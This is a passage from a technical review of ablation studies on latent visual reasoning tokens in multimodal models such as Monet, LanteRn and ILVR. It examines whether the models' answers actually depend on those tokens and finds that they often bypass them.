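Here m is the part of the token that all inputs share, a is the token's response to the input, b is the answer's response to the token, and c is the strength of the direct route. Substituting z gives

y = b · m + (a · b + c) · x

The input's effect on the answer through the latent token is the product a · b, where a is the input's effect on the token's state and b is that state's effect on the answer. The product is zero if either factor is zero. Similarity across inputs is evidence about a but not about b, and a can be small when b is large. In Qwen3-4B, for example, the state of a text's first token is nearly the same on every input, yet setting that state to zero sharply lowers accuracy.

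The size of the effect also depends on what replaces z. Suppose m = 10, a = 0.1 and b = 5, and x lies between −1 and 1. Replacing z with the shared value of 10 changes y by at most 0.5, while replacing it with 0 changes y by about 50. So if latent tokens are nearly the same on every input, exchanging them between inputs is a weak test of b, because the answer would barely change even if it depended heavily on the shared part.

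### Replacing the tokens

Li and colleagues gave Monet the same vector at every latent position on every question. Accuracy on V\* went from 82.7% to 83.3%, which is one more correct answer out of 191. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point on HR-Bench-4K, a test of detail in high-resolution images, and by 0.7 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite. Monet still led Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from, by 6.9 points on V\* and by 2.1 points on HR-Bench-4K, down from 3.1. Most of Monet's gain on those two benchmarks therefore didn't depend on having different latent tokens for different images.

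The researchers don't say where the shared vector came from. If it resembled Monet's usual latent tokens, the test removed only the small part that varies between inputs. They tested a wider range of replacements on Mirage.

| Latent tokens in Mirage | After training with targets | After training without targets |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 64.2% | 77.0% |
| One shared vector | 64.0% | 77.2% |
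| Own tokens plus noise | 64.0% | 76.7% |
| Noise only | 64.5% | 76.2% |
| Values close to zero | 65.0% | 35.5% |

The last figure is the only large drop, and Li and colleagues report that the model began to repeat itself. Mirage may need something that all its latent tokens share, such as a normal length, without needing anything specific to the puzzle. The drop could equally come from a breakdown unrelated to reasoning.

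Viveiros and colleagues ran a broader set of tests on ILVR, LVR, LanteRn and Monet. They replaced the latent tokens with zeros, random noise, or the oracle latents of a region cropped from an unrelated image. They also skipped the tokens by inserting the end marker directly after the start marker. On VisCoT, where helper images exist, they could also supply the correct oracle latents. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with SFT for models before reinforcement learning and RL for models after it.

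| Latent tokens | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn SFT | LanteRn RL | Monet SFT | Monet RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62 | 73 | 78 | 83 | 76 | 83 |
| Correct oracle latents | 63 | 77 | 79 | 83 | 77 | 86 |
| From an unrelated crop | 64 | 73 | 78 | 82 | 75 | 81 |
| Noise | 61 | 74 | 80 | 82 | 71 | 82 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 79 | 82 | 41 | 85 |
| None | 60 | 78 | 79 | 82 | 78 | 83 |

The oracle latents are the most informative row because they test whether poor latent tokens limit accuracy. If so, correct ones should have raised accuracy clearly, but the largest gain was 4 points, for LVR, which did slightly better still with no latent tokens. Monet's 3-point gain after reinforcement learning is hardly more than the 2 points it gained from zeros. The researchers call this latent bypass, meaning that the models answer from the image and the question without using the latent tokens.

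### What the exceptions mean

Replacing or removing the states sometimes lowered accuracy considerably. For Monet before reinforcement learning, replacing them with zeros cut accuracy on VisCoT from 76% to 41%. The same model's accuracy on GQA fell from 70.2% to 41.7% with noise, 33.8% with zeros and 33.1% with no latent tokens. ILVR's accuracy on V\* fell from 63% to 46% when the researchers skipped its latent tokens.

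Noise, zeros and missing tokens are out of distribution, meaning that nothing like them appeared in training. Replacing a vector with an unfamiliar one can disrupt the model even if the original held nothing useful. A change in attention is one sign of such disruption. In LanteRn, the share of attention from the words just after the latent tokens to the latent positions rose from 0.5% to 2.2% when those positions contained zeros. For Monet after reinforcement learning, it rose from 1.9% to 7.1%. That version of Monet also tended to stop without stating an answer in the required format. Viveiros and colleagues added the opening words of a final answer for the model to complete, because these responses would otherwise have counted as errors.

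A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the content mattered, but if accuracy stays intact with even one uninformative replacement, the content wasn't necessary for it. Tokens from an unrelated crop are the best replacement, because they look like the vectors used in training and contain nothing about the question. With them, Monet kept 75% on VisCoT and 69.8% on GQA, so its collapse when the states were replaced with zeros can't come from the loss of information about the image.

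In these tests, Monet's own tokens beat the best replacement by more than 2 points on only one benchmark, BabyVision, a set of synthetic visual puzzles. Before reinforcement learning, Monet scored 36.3% with its own tokens and 31.1% with the best replacement. But always choosing the most common option would have scored 38.5%, so these scores are poor evidence of successful reasoning.

Viveiros and colleagues counted a model as reliant only if its own tokens did significantly better than every replacement, and found no such case among 18 combinations of model and benchmark. On V\* this test can miss moderate effects. Suppose a replacement changes whether the answer is right on 19 of the 191 questions. The result is significant at the 5% level only if at least 14 of those changes are for the worse, a net loss of 9 questions or 4.7 percentage points. The VisCoT results rule out much smaller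 effects, because with 3,000 questions and the same share of changed answers, a net loss of one percentage point would be significant.

A token can also influence the answer without being necessary. A model might use its latent tokens when they are helpful and rely on the image when they aren't. An unrelated crop wouldn't reveal this, because the model can easily disregard it. A stronger test is to supply latent tokens that point to a different answer.

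### When the tokens hold what the image lacks

Viveiros and colleagues suspected that the training data caused the models to ignore latent tokens. Most helper images are crops of the original, and the latent tokens are a compressed version of the crop, so they add little when the model already has access to the full image.

To test this, they first retrained LanteRn on its usual data, minus the roughly 30% of questions that a large model could answer without the image. They compared it with a model that had pause tokens in place of latent tokens and was never given the helper images. Both scored 79%, even though LanteRn received oracle latents during the test, so the latent tokens had not made the task easier.

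They then changed the data in two ways. In one experiment, they covered the relevant region of the image but left the helper image intact, so that only the latent tokens could supply the missing detail. In the other, they trained LanteRn on the rotation puzzles with Tetris-like shapes.

| Latent tokens | Original images | Relevant region masked | Rotation puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct oracle latents | 79% | 75% | 86% |
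| The model's own | not reported | not reported | 33% |
| From an unrelated helper image | 78% | 61% | 30% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% | 26% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% | 25% |
| Pause tokens, in a separately trained model | 79% | 59% | 34% |

With the region masked, removing the correct content lowered the score by 14 to 16 points, so LanteRn's architecture doesn't prevent it from using latent tokens. The same architecture with the same kind of latent token had lost no points on the original images. The gap between 79% and 75% probably reflects detail lost when the researchers averaged the region's features into a few vectors.

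A model's own latent tokens may fail to improve its accuracy because it doesn't use them or because it can't produce good ones. These controls distinguish the two explanations. On VisCoT, correct tokens help no more than empty ones, which is the result expected if the model doesn't use them. The rotation puzzles fit the second explanation. LanteRn scored 86% on them with correct (oracle) tokens and 33% with its own, which helped no more than pause tokens. Chance was 25%.

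The masked experiment can't test whether the model can learn to generate the right token from the image, because the model never sees the covered region. The rotation puzzles are a fairer test, since the input contains everything needed to work out the rotated shape.

However, these results may overstate how well the model reads the states. The dataset's sample entry labels its helper image with the name of the third shape and an angle of 270 degrees. If the label is accurate, the image shows that shape already rotated, which is the correct option. The model would only need to match the encoded shape to one of four drawings. The sample question states the rotation in words, so the hard part is carrying it out. An accuracy of 86% shows that LanteRn can use a picture of the result, but not whether it could use a picture of an intermediate step.

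The two faults also make each other harder to fix. Better latent tokens won't help a model whose answers don't depend on them, and a model that does rely on them will do badly as long as it produces poor ones. Training on crops hides the poor quality of the tokens because the model can answer without them.

### The comparison with written reasoning

Li and colleagues contrast latent tokens with CapImagine, their model, which describes the helper image in words. When they interfered with those descriptions, accuracy fell from 85.9% to 22.5% on V\* and from 74.1% to 24.0% on HR-Bench-4K. Monet's accuracy had changed by a point or less on these benchmarks. They conclude that the written descriptions have a much stronger causal effect on the answer than latent tokens do.

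But the interventions were very different. For Monet, the researchers used a vector that pointed to no particular answer. For CapImagine, they removed the answer from the model's finished response, had another language model, Qwen3-32B, rewrite the description so that it led to a wrong conclusion, and then had CapImagine continue from there. If a description says that a red scarf is blue, a model that reads its own text will tend to answer "blue". This explains how CapImagine's accuracy could fall below the level of guessing, which uninformative text wouldn't normally cause.

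A matched test would give CapImagine a description of an unrelated image, as Viveiros and colleagues gave their models an unrelated crop. Another would search for latent vectors that push Monet towards a particular wrong answer. The published comparison shows that CapImagine's answers depend on its descriptions, but the 63.4 points don't measure how much more CapImagine relies on them than Monet relies on latent tokens.

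An ablation in the same study suggests a much smaller benefit from the descriptions. The researchers trained another model on the same examples, with a single placeholder token in place of each description. It scored 82.7% on V\*, 3.2 points below CapImagine, and matched CapImagine's 74.1% on HR-Bench-4K. Most of CapImagine's accuracy can therefore be reached without descriptions. Because this model was trained without them, the ablation doesn't show how CapImagine would perform if they were removed after training.

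### Contents and boundary markers

In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo and colleagues tested the start and end markers separately from the latent tokens between them. They also built a model, MVH, to make the contents of the latent tokens as likely as possible to affect the answer. Half of its training targets summarise the whole image and its regions, and the other half represent the patches most relevant to the question.

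MVH's latent tokens varied more, with a cross-input similarity of 0.68 compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for ILVR and Monet in the same study. But replacing their contents with zeros, random vectors or a fixed vector changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points for both training stages of MVH, ILVR and Monet. In the toy model, MVH has a larger a, but its b is still small. Making latent tokens less alike is therefore not enough to make the answer depend on them.

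The team also removed the image and supplied the latent tokens that MVH had produced when the image was present. Accuracy rose from 22.8% to 27.6%, compared with 84.5% with the image, so the tokens restored about 8% of the accuracy lost by removing it. Few questions qualified for this test, and the researchers treat it as supporting evidence.

In another test, the researchers took latent states from one question (the donor) and inserted them into the model's layers while it answered another. The model gave the donor question's answer in 5.3% to 12.7% of cases, including cases where both questions were about the same image. The researchers compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but that baseline is too high because the model still had the right image and should have answered correctly more often than chance. The six models answer about two-thirds of questions correctly, so if errors are spread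 evenly over three wrong options, each wrong option gets about 11% of the answers even without the inserted states. The observed rates are close to that, so there is little sign that the inserted states carried over the donor's answer.

The markers had a much larger effect in some models. Guo and colleagues selected the questions that a model answered correctly with latent tokens and incorrectly without any. With the two markers but no latent tokens between them, most versions of MVH and ILVR still solved 78% to 100% of these questions. Some of this may be chance, since an answer that changes from right to wrong under one change of format may change back under another. Some of the groups of selected questions were also small.

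Setting the marker embeddings to zero lowered average accuracy by 58.5 points in MVH and 65.1 points in ILVR, each after its first training stage. The version of MVH trained with reinforcement learning lost 37.8 points, while Monet and the later version of ILVR lost at most 2. Without working markers, the two most affected models kept opening new latent blocks instead of answering in nearly all their runs on V\*. These models evidently rely on the markers to enter and leave latent mode at the right time, but this doesn't show that the markers improve the reasoning.

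Viveiros and colleagues obtained a different result for ILVR. Their skipping test also leaves only the two markers, but it lowered ILVR's accuracy on V\* by 17 points. They used a version of ILVR trained on different data and measured accuracy on all questions, whereas *Beyond Visual Memory* reports the share recovered among selected questions. Whether the markers are sufficient may depend on the training data as much as on the method.

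### How training can help without the tokens

If the contents of the latent tokens hardly matter, these models must outperform the ones they started from for other reasons. Ordinary fine-tuning explains much of the improvement. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 63.5% on four benchmarks and 65.8% after fine-tuning without latent tokens. Versions trained on the same data with latent tokens scored 66.5% (Monet), 66.6% (ILVR) and 67.8% (MVH), so fine-tuning alone accounts for about half to three-quarters of each gain. Li and colleagues also trained a model on Monet's data, replacing each helper image with a placeholder. Without the reinforcement learning that Monet had received, their model scored 82.7% on V\* and 72.5% on HR-Bench-4K, about the same as Monet's 83.3% and 71.0%.

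The loss that pulls latent tokens towards their targets may also improve the model indirectly, by changing the weights that latent and text positions share. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang examined this possibility with five versions of LVR, all built on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. They measured how closely the latent tokens matched their targets, compared this with accuracy on V\*, and then replaced the tokens.

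| Version of LVR | Cosine with targets | Accuracy on V\* | Change with zeros | Change with another question's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.555 | 70.2% | −2.6 | +1.6 |
| Noise added to inputs in training | 0.556 | 71.7% | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| Target loss dropped midway | 0.464 | 69.6% | −1.1 | +2.1 |
| Latent block in two stages | 0.777 | 57.1% | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| Latent block in three stages | 0.769 | 57.1% | +2.1 | +2.6 |

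Across the five versions, cosine similarity to the targets and accuracy have a correlation of −0.94. Versions that imitated the targets more closely tended to answer less accurately, contrary to the assumption behind the training loss.

The negative correlation comes from the contrast between the two staged versions, which have high cosines and low accuracy, and the other three, among which the correlation is about +0.7. The staged versions also differ in how they divide the latent block and which regions they use as targets, and either change could have lowered accuracy. Zhang, Fang and Liang give a 95% interval from −0.99 to −0.61, but they calculated it by resampling the accuracy scores for the same five versions, so it doesn't cover the uncertainty about how other versions would behave. The data show that a close match to the targets doesn't guarantee accuracy, but they don't establish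 that it harms accuracy.

The replacement tests are more convincing. No replacement changed accuracy by more than 4.2 points, although the versions themselves differed by up to 14.6 points. The tokens' contents at test time therefore can't account for most of that difference, so training must have changed something else in the model. The researchers attribute the difference to the shared weights. A linear probe's results support this explanation. The probe predicted the correct option 49% to 69% of the time from the state that produces the answer, but only 33% to 42% of the time from the latent vector, which is close to the 37% expected from always choosing the most common option.

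### Making the model use its latent tokens

ReaLVR, whose training rewards latent tokens for matching their own image better than other images, depends more on its latent tokens than standard LVR does. In *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, replacing the eight latent tokens that the answer attended to most lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.11 for ReaLVR, from 0.70 to 0.59, and by 0.04 for standard LVR. ReaLVR normally produces only eight latent tokens, so the test replaced all of them.

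These are probabilities, so one can't compare them directly with the accuracies above. If the correct option's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.59 on a question, it is still the most likely answer, and accuracy doesn't change. A replacement can therefore change the answer's probability measurably in a model whose accuracy seems unaffected. The 2.7-point limit for MVH and the 0.11 drop for ReaLVR don't establish which model depends more on its tokens.

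Removing ReaLVR's latent tokens reduced accuracy by an average of 3.0 points over four benchmarks. The loss was 4.4 points on MME-RealWorld, 4.0 on BLINK, 3.0 on HR-Bench-8K and 0.7 on MMVP. Using two tokens instead of eight lowered the average by only 0.3 points, so each token probably doesn't add an indispensable step of reasoning. This pattern could come from a small amount of visual content, a little extra computation or the familiar format of a latent block.

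A more drastic approach is to block the direct route by preventing the answer tokens from attending to the image, so that they have to rely on the latent tokens. In the toy model, c is then zero, and everything the answer takes from the image has to pass through a · b. Latent tokens that are the same for every image would raise the training loss, because the answers would have to ignore the image too. Gist tokens use this approach, since the model discards the original prompt. Monet's intermediate model applied it only to the helper image and still had access to the original, which often contained the same details. Park, Jung and Kang (2026) aim to make latent visual reasoning necessary in *Reason Through the Latent!*.

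Blocking direct access to the image loses information, because a handful of vectors can't hold as much as hundreds of image tokens. LanteRn's four-point drop with masked images is a mild example of this loss. Guo and colleagues limit their conclusions to models that keep full access to the image, and expect that a bottleneck could change how much the states' contents matter relative to their role as markers.

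### Logic and arithmetic in text-only models

The results for text-only models depend on the task. According to the summary by Viveiros and colleagues, *Do Latent Tokens Think?* found that Coconut's latent tokens had limited influence on its answers and that Coconut was more prone to learning shortcuts than a model trained to write out its steps. In the case they describe, the model had learned logical reasoning and then answered questions about world knowledge. It may have had little use for its learned steps on such questions, so the tokens' limited influence there doesn't show what they do on logic problems.

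Viveiros and colleagues report that Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, could considerably shorten or even remove the latent sequence without reducing accuracy on logic datasets. Latent tokens seemed to play a larger role in mathematics.

One plausible reason is that a model can often answer the logic problems in a single pass. In the category puzzles of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, the final answer dominated Coconut's latent tokens from the first step. Removing tokens that only repeat a finished answer doesn't reduce accuracy. The steps in a chain of multiplications are harder to skip because each result depends on the previous one and can take many values.

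In the small CODI model that Liang and Pan trained on modular arithmetic, the latent tokens contained the intermediate result, and the last input appeared only at the answer position. With inputs 3, 7 and 4, the intermediate result is 22 and the answer is 39. If the model uses the stored number, replacing these latent tokens with ones from a problem whose intermediate result is 30 should change the answer to 30 · 4 + 1 = 121, which is 21 modulo 50. An answer of 21 would show that the model had used the new number, while inserting a random vector could only show that theesulting disruption affected the answer. Brauer and colleagues did this kind of swap on rows of dots and found that the answer to the problem that supplied the new states rose sharply in the ranking.

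### How a token without content can add computation

A token can help even if the vector that enters the model at its position is the same on every input. At each additional position, the model's layers can attend to the question and compute something from it, and later tokens can then attend to the result. Rows of identical dots seem to have helped DeepSeek V3 in this way.

Pause tokens and latent tokens add different kinds of computation. In a model with L layers, the longest chain of operations from the question to the next word is L layers long, however many pause tokens there are. After k latent tokens, the chain can be up to (k + 1) · L layers long, which in principle allows calculations with more consecutive steps.

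*Cosine Misleads* describes inserting the replacement vector before the first layer, after which the position runs through the network as usual. Even a vector of zeros doesn't stay zero, because attention adds information from the image and the question in the first layer. Replacing all the latent vectors this way breaks the long chain and turns the latent tokens into something like pause tokens. Unchanged accuracy therefore shows that the model didn't need the vectors fed back through the loop, but it may still have needed the positions.

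Skipping the latent tokens removes their positions as well as their contents, so comparing it with replacing only the contents helps to separate the explanations. LVR scored 83.7% on GQA without latent tokens and 78.1% with them, so the extra computation didn't help there. On V\*, ILVR scored 63% with its own tokens, 65% with zeros and 46% with none, so its accuracy depended on the positions, or at least the usual format, but not on the contents. On GQA, Monet before reinforcement learning did about equally badly with zeros and with no tokens, but did well with tokens from an unrelated crop. Extra computation can't explain this, since zeros leave the positions in place. Monet seems to have needed vectors of a familiar kind.

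On the rotation puzzles, models scored 8 to 9 points above chance with either LanteRn's own latent tokens or pause tokens. The extra positions may have helped, but Viveiros and colleagues don't report a model trained on the puzzles without extra tokens, which might have scored the same. Measuring the benefit of computation separately from that of format would require training models with the same markers but different numbers of pause tokens between them, including none.
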